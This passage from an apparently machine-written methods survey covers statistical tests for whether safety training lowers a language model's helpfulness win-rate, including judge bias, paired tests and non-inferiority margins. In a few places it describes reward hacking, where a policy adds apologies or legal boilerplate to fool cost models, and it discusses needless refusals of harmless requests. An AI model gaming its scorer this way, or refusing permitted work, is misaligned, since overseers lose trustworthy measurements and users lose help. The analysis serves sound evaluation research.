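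The BeaverTails reward model chose the answer that annotators had ranked higher in 78.1% of held-out pairs, so it made many mistakes that a policy could exploit. Ji and colleagues show that reward scores rose and cost scores fell after Safe RLHF training, but these scores apparently come from the same two models that guided the training. The SafeDPO study illustrates how much this can matter. In that study, Safe RLHF scored well above the helpfulness-only model on a reward model similar to the one used in training, but well below it on an independent one.

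The annotation guidelines suggest what some of these quirks might be. Annotators had to rank a flat refusal below a safe answer with more advice, objective facts or legal grounds. The rule is sensible, but a cost model trained on the rankings may learn to recognise the usual wording of such answers rather than their substance. A policy could then lower its cost by adding a sentence about the law without otherwise making the answer safer.

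When both models in a comparison were trained with the same scorer, some of the inflation in their scores cancels. In the cross-play study, the difference between the tail-sensitive and risk-neutral models is biased only if one learned to exploit the shared classifier more than the other. This is possible, because some tail-sensitive models drifted slightly more than the risk-neutral ones, but nothing suggests that the effect was large.

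Horwitz and colleagues list "unseen preference models trained on the same data" among their planned tests for reward hacking. Such a model would not share the first classifier's random errors, but it would still learn any bias towards safety in the labels. A judge trained on different data would therefore be a stronger check.

### Apologies, refusals and other cues

Safety training changes the style of answers as well as their content, and language-model judges respond to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests this by adding an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. The apology does not make a dangerous answer safer, but a judge may treat it as a sign of safety because models often apologise when they refuse. Other tests add a fake authoritative source, or reword an answer at greater length without changing its meaning. The study concludes that language models are not robust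 to such changes when they evaluate safety.

These tests concern safety verdicts, so the most direct risk is an inflated safety win-rate. If a preference judge gives credit for safety, some of the error would also affect the preference win-rate. A model that learned to apologise more often could then raise both win-rates without improving.

Training a model to give bare refusals makes some of its answers shorter, while training it to explain itself and offer alternatives makes them longer. A judge that favors long answers will therefore exaggerate the loss in helpfulness in the first case and understate it in the second. Answer order is less of a concern because researchers can show each pair both ways round. But position may decide the verdict when two models refuse in nearly the same words, and safety training makes such pairs more common.

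Pasch's comparison found the clearest known difference between human and automated judges: language models rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do. In the Arena data, an ethical refusal lowered the win-rate by about 35 points. Suppose an automated judge lowered it by only 15, and safety training made a model refuse an extra 5% of prompts. The model's win-rate would then fall by 1.75 points with human judges but by 0.75 with the automated judge.

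Automated judges are much more dependable for counting refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three language models checked translations and summaries of court material. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For disclaimers, kappa was between 0.75 and 0.80. The researchers also tried to score quality, but left it out because the judges agreed only roughly. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since three models can make the same mistake. Still, it seems reasonable to let a model count the refusals and to ask people how much each one matters.

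### Checks that separate helpfulness from safety

None of the usual checks deals with every problem, so a careful study would need more than one.

| Check | Problem it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A judge trained on different data | Quirks learned from the training scorer | The new judge may also give credit for safety |
| People told to ignore safety | Credit for safety | Whether users would welcome a justified refusal |
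| Harmless prompts, scored for helpfulness alone | Credit for safety, because both answers are normally safe | Any loss on harmful requests |

Harmless prompts are probably the best place to start, because they are easy to test and closest to everyday use. They also show the kind of loss developers most want to avoid, where a model becomes vague or refuses without making anyone safer.

Human ratings also have weaknesses. In the larger version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons. They could also see each answer's "safe" or "unsafe" label before ranking it, which might have influenced them despite the guidelines. Any influence was probably small, since scores from the reward model trained on their rankings did not correlate significantly with the safety labels.

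Researchers can also measure how much weight a judge gives to safety before using it. BeaverTails has separate human rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers can easily find pairs in which the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe. A judge of helpfulness alone should choose the unsafe answer. A judge will sometimes choose the less helpful answer by mistake, and researchers can estimate how often from pairs in which both answers are safe. If a judge chooses the less helpful answer in 20% of those pairs but in 60% of the pairs where helpfulness and safety conflict, safety must account for much of the difference.

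### How judge error shrinks a drop

Random mistakes by the judge, unlike a bias towards safety, pull every win-rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is better, and a model gives the better answer in 50 of 100 comparisons. The model wins 40 of those, plus 10 that it should have lost, for a total of 50. If safety training reduces the number of better answers to 45, the model wins 36 of those, plus 11 of the 55 it should have lost. Its total is then 47, so a true drop of five points is measured as three.

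More generally, if *a* is the judge's accuracy when the tested model's answer is better and *b* is its accuracy when the opponent's is better, then

observed win-rate = a × true win-rate + (1 − b) × (1 − true win-rate)

This multiplies any true difference by a + b − 1, which is 0.6 when both accuracies are 80%. That accuracy is realistic. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong language models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The study covered general conversation with the models of the time, so its figure may not apply to refusals or newer judges.

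The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. A judge that overrates polite refusals breaks that assumption. If it wrongly gives the safety-trained model 30% of the comparisons it should have lost, instead of 20%, the model gets 36 + 16.5 = 52.5 wins per 100 comparisons, and a true loss of five points looks like a gain of 2.5. Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

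### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A researcher who has human ratings for some of the comparisons can estimate the judge's two accuracies and solve the formula for the true win-rate:

true win-rate = (observed win-rate − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

With an observed win-rate of 47% and both accuracies at 80%, the corrected win-rate is (0.47 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 45%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It also works for the over-generous judge, where (0.525 − 0.30) / 0.50 is again 45%, but only if the researcher estimates the accuracies separately for each model. However, dividing by 0.6 increases the random error by two-thirds, and estimating the accuracies adds further uncertainty.

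Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the accuracies. The automated judge scores every comparison and people rate a random sample of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's win-rate on all comparisons + (human win-rate − judge's win-rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge gives a model a win-rate of 52.5% over 2,000 comparisons. On a random 200 of these, the judge gives it 53% and people give it 46%. The correction is −7 points, so the estimate is 45.5%. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the correction comes from the human sample. A researcher would apply the method to both models, or directly to the difference between them.

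A poor judge adds little precision, however. The next table shows how many human ratings alone would match the method's precision when people have rated 200 comparisons. It assumes a win-rate near 50%, unlimited automated verdicts, and a refined version of the method that weights those verdicts optimally.

| Judge's agreement with people | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|
| No automated judge | 200 |
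| 80% | About 310 |
| 90% | About 560 |
| 95% | About 1,050 |

If an automated judge agrees with people 80% of the time, even millions of its verdicts reduce uncertainty only about as much as 110 extra human ratings would. The large test sets that automated judging makes possible can therefore make results look more precise than they are. Reducing the uncertainty much further requires either a better judge or more human ratings.

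Collecting human ratings where the judge is least reliable also helps. Fisch and colleagues (2024) developed a stratified version of prediction-powered inference for evaluating language models, which corrects each group of examples separately. For a performance tax, the natural groups are comparisons with and without a refusal. Automated judges can sort comparisons into these groups well, and people can then rate a larger share of those that contain refusals. The researcher weights each group by its true share of the test set, so the extra ratings don't distort the overall result.

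Any of these corrections moves the estimate towards what the human raters were judging. If they chose the answer they liked better overall, the corrected win-rate still includes their own preference for safety, so it is the right measure of whether people like the safety-trained model less. To find out whether the model has become less helpful, a researcher has to ask the raters about helpfulness alone.

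## How to test whether a win-rate has dropped

Even with a perfect judge, two equally good models will rarely have exactly the same win-rate on a limited set of prompts. A researcher who sees a drop of two points has to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce. The calculation is short but easy to get wrong when a study collects many verdicts on each prompt.

### Choosing the comparison

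To test whether safety training has lowered a model's win-rate, a researcher can compare the safety-trained model directly with the control and check whether it wins less than half of the comparisons. Alternatively, the researcher can compare both models with the same opponents and check whether the safety-trained model has a lower win-rate than the control.

Besides matching models of similar strength, a head-to-head comparison takes one verdict per prompt instead of two. It is also less noisy than comparing both models with a shared opponent, unless the two models mostly win and lose on the same prompts. With single win-or-lose verdicts and win-rates near 50%, a head-to-head result has a standard deviation of 50 points across prompts. The difference between two results against a shared opponent has a standard deviation of 71 points if the results are uncorrelated, and 50 points if their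 correlation is 0.5.

Shared opponents are the right choice for testing how the model would fare against other products. Published leaderboard scores are a poor substitute for either design. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leaderboard error bars pool comparisons with many other models, and so lose what is specific to the two models of interest.

### One difference per prompt

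Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their overall averages. For win-rates against shared opponents, the procedure is:

1. Choose the prompts, the opponents, the number of responses and the rule for ties before looking at any results.
2. Have both models answer every prompt, several times if possible.
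3. For each model and prompt, average the verdicts over all responses and opponents.
4. On each prompt, subtract the average for the model trained without the safety component from the average for the safety-trained model.
5. Take the mean of these differences, which estimates the change in win-rate.
6. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts, which gives the standard error.
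7. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean for a 95% interval.

In a head-to-head comparison, step 4 subtracts 50% from the safety-trained model's average instead.

Suppose the original model wins 82% of the time over 100 prompts and the safety-trained model wins 80%. The mean difference is −2 points, and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 / √100 = 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6.9 to +2.9 points. The data are compatible with either a drop or a rise in win-rate.

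Because the interval includes zero, the drop is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.42, which means that if the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 42% of the time.

Pairing the results by prompt makes the interval much narrower, because some prompts are hard for both models and subtracting one model's result from the other's removes that shared difficulty. If each model's win-rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, an analysis that ignores the pairing has a standard error of √(30²/100 + 30²/100) = 4.2 points. Its interval runs from −10.3 to +6.3, and it would need about 290 prompts to match the precision of the paired analysis.

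### Why each verdict is not a separate observation

Four responses from each model against eight opponents, as in the cross-play by Horwitz and colleagues, make 32 verdicts per prompt, so 100 prompts give each model 3,200 verdicts. Treating them all as independent in the example above would reduce the standard error to 0.98 points and narrow the interval to between −3.9 and −0.1, so the same data would appear to show a significant drop.

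That interval is too narrow because the 32 verdicts share a prompt. If safety training makes the model evasive about one medical question, all four of its responses may lose to all eight opponents. The researcher has then counted one prompt 32 times, and the extra verdicts give no information about how the model would handle a different one.

The loss of information depends on how closely the verdicts within a prompt agree. With *m* verdicts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is larger than the naive figure by a factor of

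1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 32 verdicts and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 7.2, so the true standard error is 2.7 times the naive one. Averaging within each prompt first avoids the problem without estimating ρ. The result still applies only to the eight chosen opponents and may not hold against a ninth.

Some prompts may also be related, for example as versions of the same request, and each group of related prompts is then one unit. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that allowing for such groups made standard errors 1.1 times as large on one reading test, 3 times as large on another, and 1.9 times as large on a test with the same maths questions in several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats paraphrases of a question as one unit for this reason. That 2026 study also cites Messing's finding that standard errors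 in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates. A small maths model answered sets of 100 problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval, which ignores templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. A researcher who generates harmful requests from a few templates would face the same problem.

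Grouping prompts by category of harm could greatly increase the number needed to establish a drop in win-rate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, grouped the questions of a large knowledge test into 14 subjects and compared models of neighbouring rank. For most pairs, the grouping made little difference. For one pair, it raised the number of questions needed to establish the gap from 432 to 13,621, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. Safety training could easily produce this pattern if it mainly affects answers about a few topics, such as medicine or sex.

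Whether to correct for it depends on how the researcher chose the categories. In another of Qiu's experiments, ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one test set to the next, and 99% when it was fixed. So a researcher who fixes the number of prompts in each category of harm can treat individual prompts as the units, and the conclusion then applies to that mix of categories.

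### More responses or more prompts

Sampling several responses per prompt reduces the noise from randomness in what a model writes, but not the noise from differences between prompts. Suppose the true effect of safety training varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the randomness of single responses adds a standard deviation of 30. With *K* responses per prompt from each model, the per-prompt differences between the models have a variance of 20² + 30²/*K*. Four responses give a standard deviation of 25 points, the figure used in the worked example.

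| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.6 points | ±7.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.1 points | ±4.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 |

The second and fourth rows both need 400 responses from each model, but the one with more prompts is clearly more precise. Repeated responses to the same prompt are most useful when good prompts are scarce.

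Averaging many answers to each question can help a great deal. Wang found that when two language models are compared on the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers needed a difference of 11 points for significance. Pairing the results by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two sources of noise may differ for preference verdicts.

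Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. A model that refuses a borderline request 30% of the time at its normal temperature might never refuse it at a very low one, and the test would then miss any drop in win-rate caused by those refusals.

### Bootstrap and sign-flip tests

Two other methods use the same 100 differences and rely less on formulas. A paired bootstrap draws 100 of the differences at random, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. It records the mean of each draw and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those means is the interval, which in the worked example would again run from about −7 to +3. Drawing differences keeps the two models' results on each prompt together, which preserves the benefit of pairing that would be lost by drawing separately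 for each model.

A sign-flip permutation test starts by assuming that safety training made no difference, so the two models' labels are interchangeable on every prompt and each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, describes the same test as randomly swapping the model labels for each example.

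With four prompts, the p-value can be calculated by hand. If the differences are −20, −10, −5 and +5, they add up to −30. There are 16 ways to assign the signs, and six give a total of 30 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 6/16, or 37.5%. The p-value for the worked example with 100 prompts would be about 42%, the same as before. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the direct formula and a simple test on the signs give nearly the same answer for win-or-lose outcomes.

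The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends for paired results in software engineering, can give a very different answer from a test of the mean. It ranks the differences by size, then compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. Suppose safety training improves the win-rate by 1 point on 90 prompts and lowers it by 40 points on the other ten, where the model now refuses. The mean change is a loss of 3.1 points. But the ranks of the gains add up to 4,095 and those of the losses to only 955, so the result would favor the safety-trained model. A researcher who wants to know whether the average win-rate has dropped should test the mean.

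Rare, large losses make every method less reliable when there are few prompts. If a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, a sample of 100 will contain no such refusal about 13% of the time. The bootstrap cannot resample a loss that isn't in the sample, so its interval will be too narrow.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify using 1.96 standard errors. In their simulations with 100 right-or-wrong questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and update it with the data. Miller considers the usual formula sufficient when there are many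 questions.

The disagreement matters little with 500 questions, where Kotawala found false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5% for five standard tests, including the paired bootstrap. With 100 prompts, the ordinary interval is slightly too narrow, so a barely significant result deserves caution. With a dozen prompts, as in an analysis of the worst eighth of a stratum, it is not safe to use.

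### Single verdicts and ties

McNemar's test suits cases where each model has only one win-or-lose verdict per prompt against a shared opponent. It uses only the prompts on which the two models' outcomes differ, as in this invented example.

| | Safety-trained model wins | Safety-trained model loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model wins** | 45 | 15 |
| **Original model loses** | 10 | 30 |

The win-rate falls from 60% to 55%. On 75 prompts both models won or both lost, so those prompts do not favour either one. The other 25 split 15 to 10, and they should split about evenly if the models were equally good. The test statistic is (15 − 10) / √(15 + 10) = 1, which gives a p-value of 32%. An exact test, which calculates the chance that 25 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10, gives 42%.

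The exact version is safer when very few prompts differ, but it misses slightly more real differences. The choice of version can determine whether a borderline result is significant. When Kotawala compared two models on 10,042 questions, a gap of 0.46 points was significant by the ordinary version (p = 0.049) but not by the exact one (p = 0.054). Researchers should therefore choose the version before they see the data.

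McNemar's test does not work with averages over several responses or with a judge's probabilities. Those need the mean-difference procedure, which also handles ties easily if a tie counts as half a win.

If a safety-trained model wins 30 of 100 head-to-head votes, loses 40 and ties 30, counting each tie as half a win gives a win-rate of 45%, with an interval of 37% to 53%. Excluding ties gives 30 wins out of 70, or 43%, with an interval of 31% to 54%. The drop looks larger without the ties, but the p-value is about 23% either way, because a tie favours neither model. Counting ties as losses would make the test invalid, because two equally good models that tie 30% of the time would each have a win-rate of 35%, not 50%.

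### How many comparisons a small drop needs

When two models are equally preferred, each head-to-head comparison without a tie is like a coin toss. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the win-rate is 50 / √100 = 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side. A model with a measured win-rate of 48% could easily have a true win-rate of 55% or 40%.

A researcher can work out the required number in advance by choosing a power, which is the probability that the test finds a drop of a given size. For a power of 80% at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts is

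n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / drop)²

If the true win-rate is 48% rather than 50%, the drop is 2 points and the standard deviation is 50 points, so the test needs about 4,900 decisive comparisons. The next table gives other cases. Its last column applies to averaged results like those in the worked example.

| True drop | Single head-to-head verdicts | Averaged results with a standard deviation of 25 points |
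|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 prompts | 50 prompts |
| 5 points | 790 prompts | 200 prompts |
| 3 points | 2,200 prompts | 550 prompts |
| 2 points | 4,900 prompts | 1,200 prompts |
| 1 point | 19,600 prompts | 4,900 prompts |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many prompts. The averaged design needs fewer prompts but many more verdicts on each, so it does not necessarily save money.

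Rearranging the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is seven points in the worked example. If a stratum of 100 prompts in the study by Horwitz and colleagues had the same standard deviation, a test would detect a real two-point drop only about one time in eight. Their finding of "no statistically significant drop" would therefore be likely whether or not the drop exists. Showing that a drop is too small to matter requires a different test, with a non-inferiority margin.

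Published benchmarks with far more questions have the same problem. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on four of them and calculated how many questions would be needed to detect each observed gap with 80% power. The benchmarks had enough questions for every gap above five points, but for none of the seven gaps of two points or less.

Two mistakes are easy to make with these formulas. Kotawala shows that taking the sample size some common power calculators give for unpaired data, then adjusting it for pairing in the obvious way, produces half the correct number. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028. Miller's worked example errs in the opposite direction. It gives 969 questions to find a three-point difference, but it uses a variance of 1/9 where his stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would require about 730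 questions.

### Testing many differences at once

A cross-play evaluation with eight opponents, three metrics (preference, safety and combined win-rate) and four strata produces 96 tests of one model against its control. If the two models were equally good in every respect, about five of the 96 would still be significant at the 5% level, and two or three of those would look like drops.

The false alarms would probably also cluster, because the tests share prompts, responses and a judge. An unlucky set of prompts can produce a drop against several opponents at once, so five significant drops on the same stratum may be little more evidence than one.

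The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 96 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05%, so a difference must exceed 3.47 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the worked example, this raises the smallest significant drop from 4.9 points to 8.7. The correction also lowers the chance of detecting a true drop of seven points with 100 prompts from 80% to 25%. Returning to 80% would take 2.4 times as many prompts.

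This strictness makes it easier to report that safety training did not lower the win-rate, whereas in most research it works against the researcher, who hopes to find an effect. Running more tests makes the threshold even harder to reach. A long table in which no drop remains significant after correction is therefore weak evidence that there is no drop.

Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's method applies Bonferroni's threshold only to the smallest p-value, then relaxes it step by step for the rest, so it always finds at least as many differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of any false alarm, so it suits a search for categories of harm that deserve a closer look. Both methods still miss more real drops than a single test at the 5% level.

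A researcher does better to name one primary comparison in advance. To test whether safety training lowers performance, a sensible choice is preference win-rate on ordinary prompts, head to head against the same model trained without the safety component. That test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the researcher can spend most of the budget on giving it enough prompts. If harmless and harmful requests matter equally, the researcher can run two primary tests, each at the 2.5% level, but each then needs about 21% more prompts. The other comparisons are still worth publishing, with their confidence intervals, as leads to test on new prompts.

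The researcher must also fix the number of prompts in advance, because checking the result after every batch and stopping as soon as it is significant gives several chances for a false alarm. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of the knowledge test they roughly doubled the number of questions required.

The researcher can check the procedure by comparing two samples of responses from the same model, as the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. If this test is repeated on many sets of prompts, it should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. If it finds one much more often, the intervals are too narrow, most likely because the analysis still counts related verdicts as independent. The researcher can then replace a few per cent of one sample with refusals and check whether the test detects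 the resulting drop.

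## How to show that any drop is too small to matter

When a test finds no significant drop in win-rate, either there was no drop or the test was too small to detect it. Horwitz and colleagues report "no statistically significant drop", but this could mean either, because 100 prompts are too few to reliably detect a drop much smaller than seven points if results vary as much as in the earlier worked example.

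Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or claimed the equivalence of two treatments. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a non-significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a limit fixed in advance.

### The non-inferiority test

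No finite sample can prove that two win-rates are exactly equal, as *Through the looking glass* points out for medical treatments. Researchers can instead choose a margin, the largest drop that would still be unimportant, and use a non-inferiority test to check whether the true drop is smaller. An ordinary test assumes no difference until the data show one, whereas a non-inferiority test assumes a drop at least as large as the margin until the data rule it out.

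1. Fix the margin M before collecting any data.
2. Calculate the change in win-rate (safety-trained model minus control) and its standard error from the per-prompt differences.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from the change to get a one-sided 95% lower bound.
4. Claim non-inferiority only if this bound is above −M.

The bound is the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* says the CONSORT reporting guideline for clinical trials recommends this interval. A model whose true drop equals the margin will wrongly pass the test about 5% of the time.

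In the earlier worked example, the win-rate fell by two points with a standard error of 2.5. The lower bound is −2 − 4.1 = −6.1 points, so the data can't rule out a three-point drop. The next table compares this result with three other invented ones, all with a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Measured change | Prompts | Lower bound | Significant drop? | Non-inferior with a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
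| −2 points | 100 | −6.1 | No | No |
| 0 points | 400 | −2.1 | No | Yes |
| −1 point | 3,900 | −1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 points | 400 | −7.1 | Yes | No |

An ordinary test has the same outcome for the first two results, but only the second supports a claim that any drop is small. The third shows a real drop that is too small to matter.

For an 80% chance of passing, the number of prompts is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / (M − true drop))²

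| Margin | No true drop | True drop of 1 point | No true drop, single head-to-head verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 155 | 240 | 620 |
| 3 points | 430 | 970 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | Not possible | 15,500 |

The first two columns of results use a standard deviation of 25 points, and the last uses 50. If the true drop is as large as the margin, the test is unlikely to pass, however many prompts it uses. With 100 prompts and a three-point margin, the test would pass only a third of the time even if the two models were equally good.

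The four strata in Horwitz and colleagues contain 436 prompts, slightly more than the 430 needed to rule out a three-point drop. If no prompt appears in two strata and the standard deviation is about 25 points, pooling the existing results could provide a reasonable test. The conclusion would apply to that mix of prompts, which has far more severe and conflicting cases than everyday use.

A flaw that hides differences makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The telemedicine review calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". A judge that is right 80% of the time shrinks a true three-point drop to 1.8 points, so the researcher has to use a margin of 1.8 points on the measured win-rates. That raises the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 1,200. Very weak opponents also hide differences. The earlier check with planted refusals would reveal either problem.

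### Choosing a margin

The margin is a judgement about how large a drop matters, and *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* advises researchers to specify and justify it beforehand. Otherwise, a researcher who had already seen the bound of −6.1 could choose a margin of seven points so that the result passes.

In medicine, one way to set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable drop, is to base it on how much the existing treatment helps. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy (PERT)* describes this fixed-margin approach, which the US Food and Drug Administration recommended in 2016. Researchers take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the existing treatment's advantage over a placebo, then choose a margin that preserves a meaningful part of that advantage, typically at least half.

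The SFT model is the nearest equivalent of a placebo for a language model. Suppose preference training without a safety component raises the SFT model's win-rate against a shared opponent by 30 points, with a 95% interval of 24 to 36. If the safety-trained model must keep at least half of the 24 points, the margin is 12 points. Meeting that margin would show only that the model keeps a good part of the benefit of preference training, and most developers would consider a 12-point loss serious. The method is therefore better for setting an upper limit on the margin than for choosing it.

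Converting the margin into refusals better shows what users would experience. In the Chatbot Arena data, an ethical refusal lowered the win-rate by about 35 points. At that rate, a three-point drop equals refusing one extra request in 12, and a one-point drop equals refusing one in 35. A three-point margin seems too generous for harmless everyday requests.

A larger margin may be reasonable if the safety gain is large. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* similarly argues that a slightly less effective drug may be acceptable when it is less toxic and the disease is rarely fatal. Developers and users may disagree about how much helpfulness to give up, so researchers should publish the lower bound so that readers can compare it with their own margin.

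Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer makes three safety updates and tests each one only against the previous version with a three-point margin, all three could pass while the win-rate falls by almost nine points. Comparing every version with the same original control avoids this.

### Claims about every opponent

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the win-rate falls by less than three points against each of eight opponents. All eight tests have to pass, but each can use the ordinary 5% level without a Bonferroni correction. If the claim is false, the true drop is at least three points against some opponent. The test for that opponent passes no more than 5% of the time, so all eight pass together no more than 5% of the time.

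Requiring all eight tests to pass makes a true claim harder to establish, and each extra opponent adds to the difficulty, unlike in a search for significant drops. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all eight pass only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 880 prompts instead of 430, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points against each opponent. Results against different opponents usually rise and fall together, so the number of prompts needed would be somewhat lower.

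Horwitz and colleagues call their risk-adjusted methods "Pareto-dominant", meaning at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. To support that claim statistically, the methods would need to pass a non-inferiority test on preference against every opponent and show a significant gain on a safety measure chosen in advance.

### Noise from training runs

The calculations so far compare two particular trained models. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between runs, because the random seed affects the order of the data and the responses that the model samples during training. With *R* runs of each method, all tested on the same *n* prompts, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

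(standard deviation across prompts)² / n + 2 × (standard deviation across runs)² / R

More prompts reduce only the first term. The next table assumes standard deviations of 25 points across prompts and two points across runs.

| Runs of each method | Standard error with 430 prompts | Standard error with unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
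| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

To have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point drop, a study needs a standard error of 1.2 points. It can't reach that with only one run of each method, however many prompts it uses.

Many studies train only three models with each method, which also leaves the variation between runs very uncertain. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the measured value to six times as large. The 95% interval for the average therefore extends 2.5 measured standard deviations on either side of it, compared with 1.1 if the true standard deviation were known. If the two methods were equally good, the safety-trained model would still do worse in all three pairs of runs one time in eight by chance.

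Experiments by Chittepu and colleagues on dominance constraints show how much this matters. The intervals below are calculated from their published mean and standard deviation over three runs. Each variant's reduction in weighted cost is measured relative to Safe RLHF and on its own scale.

| RAD weights | Reduction in weighted cost | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 56.6 | 10.4 | 31 to 82 |
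| Wang | 27.9 | 15.0 | −9 to 65 |
| Exponential | 22.2 | 10.0 | −3 to 47 |
| Power | 9.5 | 8.7 | −12 to 31 |

Only the CVaR variant's reduction is clearly above zero. The intervals for the other three variants, uniform, linear and VaR, also include zero.

Ruling out a small drop in win-rate is just as hard with three runs. If three paired runs show no drop on average but their differences have a standard deviation of three points, the one-sided lower confidence bound on the change is −5.1 points. The runs would rule out a drop of three points or more only if the standard deviation were below 1.8 points.

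### Differences in how studies train and test

Changing the seed shows how much results vary when every other setting stays the same, but those settings often differ between studies. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) examines this for a related problem, where fine-tuning a safe model for an ordinary task makes it less safe. It compares two widely cited methods for preventing this loss of safety, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA. The original experiments on the two methods differed in the layers trained, the learning rates, the number of passes through the data, the harmful questions and the evaluators, so their published results can't show which method works better.

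Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four combinations of settings for each, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from several benchmarks. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data, then improved. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended with a rate of harmful responses similar to the one they started with. A researcher who stopped training early could therefore conclude that fine-tuning harms safety, when longer training might have shown almost no effect.

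The evaluator also affected the results. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered safety prompts with a single character, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The share of harmful responses and the share of requests that a model complied with sometimes showed different effects of fine-tuning.

They recommend choosing training settings by how well the model performs its intended task. To measure a performance tax, researchers would tune the safety-trained model and the control by the same rule on one set of prompts, then compare them on another. Horwitz and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which removes accidental differences, but that rate may suit some methods better than others. If it suits the control poorly, the tax will look too small, and a non-inferiority test could pass for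 that reason alone.

### Uncertainty in the worst results

A tail measure uses only a small part of the test set. For example, CVaR at 0.125 on 100 prompts averages only the worst 12.5 results. Horwitz and colleagues make the same point in their theoretical appendix, where the effective sample size is the number of observations times the fraction in the tail.

The uncertainty is larger than an ordinary average of 12 prompts would suggest, because a new sample also changes where the tail begins. For tail fraction α, the variance of the estimate is approximately

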